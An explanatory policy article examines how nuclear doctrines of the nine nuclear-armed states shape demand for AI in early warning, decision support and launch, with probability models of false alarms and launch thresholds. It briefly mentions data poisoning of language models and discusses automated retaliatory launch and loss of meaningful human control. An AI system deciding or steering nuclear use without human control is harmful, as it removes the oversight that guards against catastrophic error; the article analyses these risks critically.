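# How Nuclear Doctrine Shapes the Use of AI in Nuclear Command and Control

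## Nuclear command systems and the jobs AI can do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, command posts and procedures through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and order a nuclear strike or hold one back. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Their doctrines differ on when they would use these weapons. Some promise never to use them first, others reserve the right to, and a few prepare to launch while an enemy's missiles are still in the air. Artificial intelligence has become good at much of the work that NC3 involves, such as sorting sensor data, finding objects in images and drafting plans. It is an open question whether the differences in doctrine lead these countries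 to want different things from AI.

Nuclear command systems vary widely between countries. The American one comprises more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems by some estimates, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The United States and Russia still run architectures from the Cold War. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to work around, so it can add new technology faster. India and Pakistan keep command centralised and close to the political leadership, so an enemy would need to hit fewer places.

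US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, and NC3 is the equipment, people and procedures that carry out this authority. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). A government can keep every decision in human hands and still use AI throughout its NC3.

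### One warning, from sensor to launch

The American system is by far the best documented. It handles a warning in roughly six steps: detection, assessment, consultation, decision, transmission of the order and launch.

The first sign of a missile attack would probably be heat from a rocket motor's plume, detected by satellites with infrared sensors. Ground radars track the objects in flight, and aircraft with radar fill some of the gaps. Software already does the first sorting by comparing each signal with preset thresholds for heat and trajectory, and it generates an alert when a signal crosses them. Saltini and colleagues describe one important check in US practice, known as dual phenomenology, which requires at least two independent sensor systems to agree for an alert.

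Newer AI could do the sorting better. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that classifies objects as missiles or non-missiles by their speed, shape and altitude, to reduce false tracks. In September 2026 the trade press reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit planned software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) relays both reports and does not indicate that either product is in service.

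The next step is assessment, in which the US Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system merges the raw feeds and software calculates each incoming weapon's trajectory, likely point of impact and time remaining. Other tools check the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm, and analysts verify the output. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, already has an AI tool, Pathfinder, for part of this work. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to be in separate systems. AI could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, tell warheads from decoys, or identify strange readings caused by a broken sensor. Agahi doubts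 that it could tell whether a launch is an attack. The difference between a test, a satellite launch and the start of a war is largely political.

A credible alert goes to command posts such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials cross-check it before taking it to top leaders. This consultation already uses decision support, which is software that sorts information, makes forecasts or proposes options for people who then decide. Programs lay out response options with their consequences, and planning modules let commanders run "what-if" cases. Newer AI could change this step more than any other. A language model could summarise the intelligence, draft options and answer questions about them, while other tools reorder target lists as enemy forces move. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable of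 more than 60 specialists. Participants thought AI might be fairly low in risk when used in weapons research but could carry extreme risk in decision support. One panellist argued that slowness is useful because diplomacy through human channels needs time, and time can calm a crisis.

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. India's government stated in 2003 that this decision belongs to a Political Council under the prime minister. Outside analysts infer from the evidence that in China it belongs to the Central Military Commission. Saltini and colleagues state that the software in today's US nuclear command system makes no launch decisions.

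After the president decides, the process is automated again. Pre-programmed software composes the order as an encrypted, authenticated message. Very-low-frequency transmitters broadcast it to submerged submarines, and E-6B aircraft can relay it if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. AI can help the message get through by choosing routes around damaged or jammed links and by spotting intruders in the network. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) give NC3 cybersecurity as their example of continuing progress, though they judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

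At the end of the command chain, crews check that the order is genuine, two people must act together, and electronic locks open only with the right codes. A machine could in principle replace the crew. Hruby and Miller, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), called automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" and advised against it.

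AI can also do plenty of useful work outside this chain. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, cites planning and predictive maintenance, in which software estimates which parts will fail.

### Rules, recognisers and language models

Writers on this subject use "AI" for at least three kinds of program, and these fail in different ways.

A rule-based program applies instructions that people wrote, such as raising an alert if the heat exceeds a set value and the path looks ballistic. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can test the program and trace any error. Mishra and Reiner note that security planners have historically favoured this transparency for nuclear work. But these programs can fail in situations their programmers didn't foresee, as in 1983, when a Soviet warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. Mishra and Reiner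 blur the category somewhat by describing "expert systems", which apply stored rules, as both deterministic and improving with experience. A fixed set of rules does not learn, and a program that rewrites its own rules loses the predictability that made it attractive.

Engineers train a pattern recogniser on many signals or images, often labelled with the right answers. Training adjusts the program's internal values until its outputs fit the examples. Such programs can find patterns in radar returns or satellite pictures that nobody could write down as rules. No country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so the training data for nuclear warning have to come from tests, space launches and simulations.

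Because attacks are so rare, even a very accurate recogniser would also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that it never misses an attack and wrongly flags only one harmless track in 100,000. If it examines 1,000 tracks a day, it will raise a false alarm about every hundred days, or about 250 over seventy years without an attack. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of false alarms but make the system more likely to miss a real attack.

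The traditional defence against false alarms is to require two sensors to agree. If a satellite and a radar each err independently once in 1,000 cases, they err together once in a million. Software that fuses the two feeds can weaken this protection, because a single fault in the fusing model may distort what both sensors appear to show. The protection remains if the fusion happens at a point where operators can still see each sensor's raw report separately.

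Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn to predict text from a vast body of writing. They can summarise, translate, answer questions and draft plans on almost any subject, whereas a recogniser does one job. They can also state falsehoods fluently, and nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer. In September 2025 Shanahan judged them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for tasks such as intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. The models have improved greatly since then, and "brittle" is now the most outdated part of his verdict. They are still opaque and still exposed to data poisoning, in which an adversary plants false material in the data that a model uses. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* includes data poisoning among the risks.

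Shanahan worries most about language models used outside NC3. An analyst could use one to summarize reports, and that summary could go into a broader assessment that reaches a president's advisers. The people who read the assessment may not know that AI wrote part of it. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. AI could influence a nuclear decision this way under any country's doctrine, and no rule about who gives the launch order would prevent it.

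### The human in the loop

Governments usually answer such worries by promising to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the system can proceed. (A human "on the loop" only supervises and can step in.) States disagree on which steps the promise covers. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon applied it to every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Read strictly, "informing" requires a person between the sensor software and the president, but it can also be read loosely enough that an officer glancing at a screen would meet the requirement.

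Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found that the terms for the human role in using weapons vary between countries and even within one country. American officials speak of "human control" over nuclear weapons but only of "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional ones, because people don't steer most guided weapons all the way to the target. That leaves some doubt about which term applies to aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. China has accepted the phrase "human control" in a joint pledge with the United States but has not made clear what it means by the phrase. India speaks of human judgement and oversight for autonomous weapons in general but says almost nothing about nuclear ones.

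Even a clear rule would not prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shanahan expects this to be worst when time is short, information ambiguous and stress extreme, as they are likely to be in a nuclear alert. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Williams writes that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on assessments that AI produced, or if events move so fast that they need AI to keep up. Doctrine partly determines how much time an officer has, and an officer with only a few minutes and one fused display satisfies the rule but may add very little.

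### Doctrines, and where the nine states stand

Doctrine is what a state says about when and why it would use nuclear weapons. Posture is how it builds, deploys and readies its forces, and the two may not match.

Part of nuclear doctrine covers whether a state may use nuclear weapons first. No first use is a promise to use them only after a nuclear attack. First use means using them before the opponent has used any. Pre-emption is first use against an opponent who seems about to attack. It often involves counterforce targeting, which means attacking the opponent's nuclear forces and command system, or decapitation, which means trying to kill the leadership or cut it off from its forces.

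Under launch on warning, a state launches after its sensors detect incoming missiles but before the missiles land. The United States officially calls its version launch under attack. Riding out an attack means waiting until weapons have landed before deciding to retaliate. This is viable only if the state has a second-strike capability, meaning it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

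A state may promise no first use and still prepare to launch on warning, reasoning that an enemy that has fired has already struck. But if the warning is false, the launch it intends as retaliation is the first use of nuclear weapons.

Every nuclear force also has to meet two competing demands. Its weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never work otherwise. Specialists call measures that serve the first demand positive controls and measures that serve the second negative controls. Saltini and colleagues list launch on warning among the positive controls, and no first use and delayed retaliation among the negative ones.

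The table separates the two matters and gives the basis for each entry. "Official text" means a published government document, law or decree. "Inference" means the entry is inferred from the state's forces or other commitments, and no government has said it outright.

| State | Who may go first | Timing of a response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | First use allowed in extreme circumstances | Keeps the option to launch under attack | Official text for both |
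| Russia | First use allowed, including against some conventional attacks | Reliable data on a missile launch against Russia can justify nuclear use | Official text for both |
| China | No first use, without conditions | Moving towards an ability to launch on warning | Official text for the promise; US government assessment for timing |
| India | No first use, except after a biological or chemical attack | Probably rides out an attack | Official text for the promise; inference for timing |
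| Pakistan | First use allowed; no full doctrine published | Not known | Officials' statements |
| United Kingdom | First use not ruled out; conditions deliberately vague | No need to launch early, given submarines at sea | Official text for first use; inference for timing |
| France | First use allowed in defence of vital interests | No need to launch early, given submarines at sea | Official text for first use; inference for timing |
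| North Korea | First use and pre-emption allowed | Automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system | Official text for both |
| Israel | No declared doctrine | Not known | None |

Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Its governments have long said that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East, a formula that leaves "introduce" undefined. Outside analysts estimate that it has several dozen warheads or more, which it can deliver by aircraft, land-based missiles and probably submarines. It has published nothing about its nuclear command system or about AI in it, so there is no declared doctrine to compare with those of the other eight nuclear-armed states.

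### How anyone knows

Specialists disagree about whether AI is in NC3 at all. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Five months later, participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable assumed that AI was already in parts of the system. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions. AI has been in NC3 for decades if the term includes rule-based warning software, and NC3 also uses machine learning if it includes NORAD's data fusion. If the question is limited to modern AI inside the formal command chain, there is almost no public evidence of its use.

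Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI into nuclear command systems has begun. Their best evidence is that in 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. They also cite OpenAI and Anthropic's work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, but that work involves research and model testing, so it shows little about command systems.

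The most systematic comparison is Saalman's survey, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in February 2026. She used open sources from China, India and the United States and sorted the material into posture, norms and weapon systems. For posture and norms she could use official texts, though the United States publishes many, China far fewer and India very few. A 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian officials declined to discuss the subject with her. For weapon systems she used technical papers, press stories and company announcements, which are plentiful for all three countries.

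This method finds things that official statements leave out, but the quality of the evidence is mixed. Saalman's executive summary lists China's DF-26 missile among the systems into which China has integrated AI-enabled functions. In the body of the survey, she makes the weaker claim that the missile relies on precision strike, which AI pattern recognition "would" enhance. Her case for AI in the American B-2 bomber is that it needs capabilities similar to the B-52's. She found no explicit mention of AI in the Trident missile. She acknowledges that information about the exact nature of the AI is not always available. Many of her entries are also aircraft, drones and missiles, which are more relevant to delivering weapons than to warning or command.

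A country that publishes a lot about its use of AI will seem to use more of it than a country that publishes nothing. Because the United States discloses more than India, a difference in disclosure could be mistaken for a difference in doctrine. Governments may not be able to judge one another much better than outside researchers can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states may have no means of verifying whether humans control each other's nuclear weapons.

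## How doctrine changes the demand for warning and speed

Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) makes the most direct case that doctrine shapes what states want from AI. The study, written for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, compares the five nuclear powers that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Saltini commissioned surveys of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, researched the American documents separately, and discussed the results with experts at two workshops.

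She uses each state's doctrine to infer, tentatively, how it would want to use AI in a war. A state with a no-first-use policy plans only to retaliate, so she expects it to focus AI on early warning, rapid response and accurate delivery of a counterattack. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France do not rule out using nuclear weapons first. She expects such states to want AI that detects threats fast enough to leave time for a limited nuclear strike, and decision support that speeds up a choice to retaliate or escalate.

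The two lists are hard to tell apart. Early warning is at the top of both, and speed matters in both. Accurate delivery appears only on the no-first-use list, though a first strike against missile silos needs accuracy even more than retaliation does. A government under attack would presumably want decision support too, but only the other list includes it.

Saltini also recorded, from each country's literature, where officials or experts see a use for AI. In the table below, "official" means she found at least one government source, and "analysts" means she found only experts outside government.

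| Function | United States | United Kingdom | France | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Official | Analysts | Official | Official | Analysts |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Official | Official | Official | Analysts | Analysts |
| Decision support | Official | Official | Official | Official | Analysts |
| Targeting and delivery | Official | Official | Official | Official | Analysts |
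| Secure communications | Official | Analysts | Official | Analysts | Analysts |

Every country has an entry for every function, whatever its doctrine. The visible differences are in official sources. France and the United Kingdom have similar doctrines, but their official sources cover different functions, and Russia has no official sources. Some of the official entries are also thin. The American and Chinese ones on early warning, as Saltini summarises them, record a wish for better warning but don't mention AI.

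She expects Russia to care about keeping its nuclear command system running after an attack, because Russian doctrine treats an attack on that system as possible grounds for nuclear use. She expects France to emphasize assured retaliation, with resilient communications and the ability to operate without AI in an extreme case. For the United Kingdom, she points to secure links with submarines on patrol. She bases her views on Britain and France mostly on their posture, meaning the forces they have, and hardly at all on their willingness to use nuclear weapons first. She allows that if China moved to launch on warning, the purpose of AI in its system would change, even if it kept its no-first-use promise.

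A no-first-use promise is compatible with launch on warning, so the promise alone doesn't show how much a state needs rapid response. A state needs it badly if it expects to lose its missiles on the ground, but has little use for it if it is content to absorb an attack before retaliating. Before using doctrine to predict anything about AI, it therefore helps to know when launching early is worth the risk.

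### When launching on a warning pays

Suppose a warning arrives and leaders assign probability p to the attack being real. If they launch and the warning is false, they have started a nuclear war, a loss of F. If they wait and the attack is real, they lose weapons, commanders and communication links they could have used, a loss of W. Each loss is measured against the better choice in the same situation, so launching during a real attack and waiting through a false alarm both have zero loss.

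The expected loss from launching is (1 − p)F, and the expected loss from waiting is pW. Launching pays only if pW is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + W)

A state whose forces would survive an attack loses little by waiting. If F is 1,000 and W is 1, its threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, so it should launch only if it is almost certain that it is under attack. With the same F, a state whose forces would mostly be destroyed might have a W of 1,000. Its threshold would then be 0.5, so it should launch as soon as an attack seems more likely than not.

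Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived this fraction at the RAND Corporation and called it the "critical risk", the probability of an enemy strike at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting. He was considering a deliberate first strike, but the algebra is the same. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, expresses it as odds, dividing the loss from wrongly attacking by the loss from wrongly holding back. In the example above, the secure state needs odds of 1,000 to 1 and the vulnerable state needs only even odds.

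Ellsberg's remedy was to make forces hard to destroy by using submarines, airborne bombers, and hardened or mobile missiles. In the limiting case, W falls to zero, the threshold rises to 1, and no warning, however good, justifies an early launch. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling also called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

Doctrine affects this calculation in several ways, some much more than others. A no-first-use promise raises F because a launch on a false alarm would break the promise, but only slightly, since F already includes a nuclear war. A firm policy of riding out attacks rules out early launch. A counterforce doctrine raises W because the enemy may launch its remaining missiles during any delay, before they can be hit. The survival of a state's own forces probably matters most, because it can change W by several orders of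 magnitude.

A serious objection to W is that it is large only if leaders still put a high value on retaliating after deterrence has failed, and some leaders might not. Once enemy missiles are in the air, launching in return won't save the cities they are aimed at. A government has good reason to make its enemies believe that it would launch early, but much less reason to launch early when an attack actually comes.

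Governments do not publish thresholds like these. In the United States, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, sensor data showing "medium or high confidence" of a threat triggers an alert to the White House, and the president may have to decide before anyone has confirmed that the warning is genuine. That phrase applies to the alert, not the launch, and it gives no probability for either.

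### What a better sensor does

How far leaders should believe an alarm depends on the sensor and on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let π be the probability of an attack before the alarm (the "prior"), d the chance that the system reports a real attack, and f the chance that it reports an attack that isn't happening. Then:

probability of attack after an alarm = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

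Suppose the system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. In calm times, the prior probability of an attack on a given day might be one in a million. An alarm then raises that probability to only about 0.09, so neither of the two states above should launch. In a crisis, the prior might be one in a thousand, and the same alarm raises it to about 0.99. At that probability, the vulnerable state should launch, but the secure one should still wait.

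Now suppose AI cuts false alarms a hundredfold.

| False alarms | Alarm on a calm day | Alarm in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| One day in 10 million | 0.91 | 0.9999 |

With the better system, the vulnerable state should launch on warning even on a calm day, because 0.91 is above its threshold of 0.5. The secure state should now launch on warning in a crisis, because 0.9999 is above its threshold of 0.999, even though its forces are as safe as before and its patient doctrine hasn't changed.

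Reducing false alarms can increase the danger of accidental war if states loosen their launch rules in response. The vulnerable state used to act on alarms only in a crisis, but now it would act on them at any time. If fewer than one day in a hundred is a crisis day, it will launch on a false alarm more often with the better system than it did before. The secure state, which never launched on false alarms before, would now occasionally do so. Both states could avoid this added risk by keeping their old launch rules, and they would still have fewer false alarms.

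These numbers are illustrative. The public does not know the real error rates, and governments may not either. Actual systems have done worse than the first row of the table, since *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes other false alarms during the Cold War besides the Soviet one of 1983. One false alarm in 10 million days is one in about 27,000 years, which is too rare for operating experience to confirm. Even a 1% chance that the true rate is a thousand times worse than the engineers believe would lower the probability that an alarm in a crisis is real to about 0.9989, which puts the secure state back below its threshold.

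Errors are also correlated between sensors that share faulty software, and they may become more common in a crisis, when the other side is moving its forces, jamming radars or breaking into networks. If false alarms from the original system became a hundred times more common, the probability that an alarm signaled a real attack would fall from 0.99 to about 0.50.

The prior is no easier to estimate. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe (2019), in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply a test from the same family and look for a suitable prior in records of combat deaths from past wars. Such data can show how severe wars tend to become, but not the chance of a missile attack at a given moment, which is a judgement about another government's intentions.

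*Out of the Loop Again* points out that AI might reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms. Engineers would still have to choose how much to reduce each error. Schelling illustrates this tradeoff with a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. A state with secure forces should use most of the improvement to reduce false alarms, while a state that fears losing its forces should use more of it to avoid missing an attack. This prediction is more specific than those in Saltini's lists, but it is hard to test because governments are very unlikely to publish their alarm settings.

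Marsh's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, uses a model of the American missile warning system to compare launch policies. It finds accidental war improbable under a policy of launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning. Marsh treats these as separate policies, although many writers use the terms interchangeably. The result fits the arithmetic if launch under attack requires more confirmation than launch on warning.

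### Forecasting an attack before it starts

A state that plans to pre-empt has to act before the enemy launches any missiles, so even a perfect missile detector would warn it too late. The state needs a forecast of what the enemy intends. This is the clearest way doctrine should change the demand for AI.

Saltini describes the idea as "predictive forecasting", in which AI would study troop movements, supply lines and other intelligence to spot threats before they emerge. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) sets out a formal method. An analyst updates the probability of an attack as each intelligence signal comes in, then decides when to alert leaders, weighing a false alert against a missed one and allowing for the time that leaders' plans require. The paper applies the method to the run-up to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. This example illustrates the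 method well, but a single attack with a known outcome does not test how well the method forecasts.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains why it would be so difficult to build a system that warns of a pre-emptive nuclear attack. A machine-learning system would have no real data on what precedes such an attack, so it could at best report that something is unusual. Experts who write rules by hand don't know the true signs either. Intelligence agencies can watch forces mobilise, but they can't know what leaders are thinking, and the leaders may not yet have decided whether to strike. The worst difficulty is that a country preparing to strike first may look just like one preparing to launch on warning because it fears being struck.

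A rough calculation shows how much that resemblance weakens a forecast. Suppose a forecasting program raises an alert in 90% of crises where the enemy is about to attack and in 10% of those where it is only taking precautions. If the chance of an attack is one in a thousand before the alert, it is still less than 1% afterward. To reach even the vulnerable state's threshold of 0.5, leaders would need to have put the chance at one in ten before the alert, so the forecast would mostly reflect their existing fears. The Soviet Union tried something similar with a program called VRYAN, which was further weakened because intelligence officers fed it what they thought their leaders believed.

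Forecasts can still tempt leaders to act. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI note in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that a state which thinks a nuclear attack is imminent may see pre-emption as its best option. A no-first-use state could want the same forecasting software so that it could disperse its mobile missiles and send submarines to sea at an early hint of danger. These steps lower W and require no launch. Outsiders therefore could not infer from the purchase of a forecasting tool alone that a government planned to strike first.

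### Flight times and the steps AI could shorten

A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile fired from a submarine off the coast can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, sometimes sooner. Ballistic missiles between India and Pakistan would take perhaps 5 to 10 minutes. Cruise missiles are much slower, but many fly so low that radar detects them only near the end of their flight. These are round figures, and actual times depend on launch point and trajectory.

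*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

Leaders have only part of a missile's flight time to decide how to respond. Ground radar cannot confirm a satellite's first alert until the missile rises above the radar's horizon, and software cannot change that. A threatened missile force also needs a few minutes before impact to receive its orders and launch. This may leave leaders ten minutes or less of a 30-minute flight, and almost no time if a submarine fires from close to shore.

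Much of the rest is already fast because rule-based programs do it. Chernavskikh's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for SIPRI (2024), lists missile targeting and guidance among the tasks these programs do. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that Russia and the United States could each retarget their whole missile force in about ten seconds. Newer AI can therefore save little time on these tasks.

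AI could save more time on work that people now do. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) suggests that AI could speed up the vetting of possible launches before they are reported to political leaders, help to tell one type of attack from another, and evaluate responses. If software cut vetting from five minutes to one, the extra four minutes would help a leader who now has ten minutes to decide, but they might give a leader who has only one minute the first real chance to deliberate. Distance and enemy submarines determine how much time a leader has, and doctrine has little effect on it.

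AI could also lengthen the warning by detecting launch preparations in satellite images. The minutes gained either way could go to the president, or planners could build them into a tighter schedule that leaves the president no extra time to decide. Horowitz and colleagues add that a shorter launch procedure gives leaders more time to think but also has fewer steps at which somebody could catch a mistake. States that plan to ride out an attack gain least from longer warning and faster procedures, because they decide after the explosions. They have more use for AI that keeps communications working and assesses the damage.

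Short missile flight times were already putting pressure on nuclear posture before AI. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark says the United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch on warning because flight times are so short.

### Fear for the second strike

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a country fears it could not retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more attractive risky automation will look. Their argument does not rely on declared doctrine. Such a country might automate its early warning to react faster, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out longer, let software choose more of the targets, or move towards automatic launch. A country that trusts its second-strike capability can accept the risk of failing to detect an attack, because it could still retaliate.

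This is a theory about W, and it accounts for cases that are hard to explain with Saltini's argument. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, yet outside analysts say it worries more about missed attacks than about false alarms. This is easier to explain if vulnerability, rather than doctrine, drives the demand for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

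The evidence for the theory is mostly deductive, with some support from Soviet history, and the theory has at least three weaknesses. First, the United States has a large submarine force but still keeps the option to launch before enemy missiles land. Counterforce planning may explain this, but that would make doctrine part of the explanation. Second, nobody can observe fear directly. If the only sign that a government feels insecure is that it automates, the theory can't be tested, so an analyst needs separate evidence, such as the number of submarines at sea or the state of the early-warning network. Third, Horowitz and colleagues themselves mention that a regime might automate its nuclear forces because it fears a coup rather than a foreign attack, and wants a few trusted people to be able to control them.

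They were also writing mainly about rule-based automation, and they thought cautious bureaucracies were unlikely to adopt machine learning early for nuclear work. AI has improved so much since 2019 that this expectation is now somewhat less reassuring. The reasoning about vulnerability applies to both technologies.

China, the United Kingdom and France are the best cases for comparing the two explanations, because the explanations make different predictions there. Under Saltini's general argument, the United Kingdom and France would want rapid decision support because they permit first use. Under the second-strike account, they would have less need for it because their submarines would survive an attack. A strict reading of China's no-first-use policy suggests that it can take its time, but worry about its retaliatory force suggests that it would want to decide quickly.

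### How AI can change posture

Su and colleagues argue that AI can also change a country's nuclear posture. AI may help a country find and track its rival's mobile launchers and submarines, guide weapons to them more accurately, and get past missile defences. The rival may then doubt that enough of its weapons would survive. It could respond by building more or different weapons, or by adopting launch on warning so that it can fire its missiles before an attack arrives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same threat to retaliatory forces and adds that swarms of autonomous weapons could disable command systems very quickly.

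Ellsberg had earlier applied this logic to a proposal to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. A Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them easily, so they would have done little to deter one. But they could have done great damage if the United States had fired first, which made waiting more dangerous for Moscow and lowered the Soviet critical risk. AI that finds hidden launchers also makes waiting more dangerous for the side whose launchers it can find. The secure state described earlier had a W of 1 and a threshold of 0.999. If a rival's new tracking software raises W to 50, the threshold drops to about 0.95. In a crisis, an alarm from the state's existing warning system means a 0.99 probability of attack, which would now justify a launch even though the state's own technology and declared doctrine have not changed.

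Schelling shows how two such states could increase each other's fear of surprise attack. A government that becomes more afraid loosens its criteria for an alarm so that it won't miss a real attack. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, so the other government has more to fear and loosens its criteria too. Depending on the numbers, this process either levels off or keeps escalating.

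There is good evidence that governments and experts worry that AI could threaten retaliatory forces. Su and colleagues cite Chinese scholars who say that China and Russia increasingly fear American tracking of mobile launchers, and a 2023 House of Lords report that acknowledged a possible threat to second-strike capabilities. There is much less evidence that this worry has changed any country's launch policy. Su and colleagues say nobody has yet directly linked AI to the early-warning networks that make launch on warning workable. The reverse influence, of AI on doctrine, is plausible but for now mostly a forecast.

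It also does not have to lead to faster launches. AI can protect a retaliatory force by defending its networks and rerouting its communications, which lowers W. Governments can also respond to a threat from AI by changing their hardware. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could expose US submarines. The report recommended putting intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers so that more would survive an attack.

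## United States: the option to launch under attack

The land-based missiles that the Livermore report proposed making mobile are now in fixed silos. The United States has about 400 of them, spread over the northern Great Plains, and their locations are public. If Russia fired at the silos, the president could either launch the missiles before the Russian warheads landed or expect to lose most of the missiles. Bombers also have to leave their bases early to survive, but unlike missiles, they can be recalled.

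Official texts give launch under attack less weight than its reputation suggests. In 2013 the Obama administration told planners to look for ways to reduce its role while keeping the capability. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also kept the capability but said the United States does not rely on it for a credible response, because US forces can withstand a first attack. They can do so mainly because of submarines, which by outside estimates carry more than half of the country's deployed strategic warheads, compared with about a quarter in silos.

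The loss from waiting through a real attack (W in the earlier formula) should therefore be fairly small for the United States, and its threshold for launching on a warning should be high. But W also includes damage to the command system, since an attack on Washington and the main command posts could leave the surviving submarines without orders. Counterforce plans raise W further, because the silo-based missiles that could be lost are among the quickest weapons for such strikes. The option has probably survived for these reasons, though this is an inference from the forces, not an official explanation.

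### Why first use stays open

The oldest reason the United States keeps the option to use nuclear weapons first is to protect its allies. It has promised to defend NATO members, Japan and South Korea, and has never ruled out a nuclear response if a conventional attack threatened to overwhelm one of them. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, notes that the 2018 and 2022 posture reviews both allow first use in extreme circumstances, in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks on the United States, its allies or its partners. The Biden administration considered a no-first-use pledge and rejected it as too risky. The commitment to allies has since become less explicit. *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy does not expressly promise to extend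 deterrence to them.

Another reason is that American officials want limited options. They worry that Russia or China could use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war and leave the president to choose between doing nothing and starting an all-out exchange. The second Trump administration has made this its main nuclear theme, but it has not published a posture review. In March 2026, a Pentagon official told Congress that the department was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a full posture review, Liang reported in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (2026).

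Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, previewed that review in Omaha in August. He said the United States needed more "rational nuclear options" and that the Pentagon would not publish the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, both said that the stated policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons had not changed.

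It is unclear whether the new options are meant to start a nuclear exchange or respond to one. Liang found little evidence either way in the Omaha remarks. In testimony that Klippenstein published in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026), Colby wrote of "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency", which sounds more like the latter. But in 2022, while out of government, he and a co-author recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and China's defence industry.

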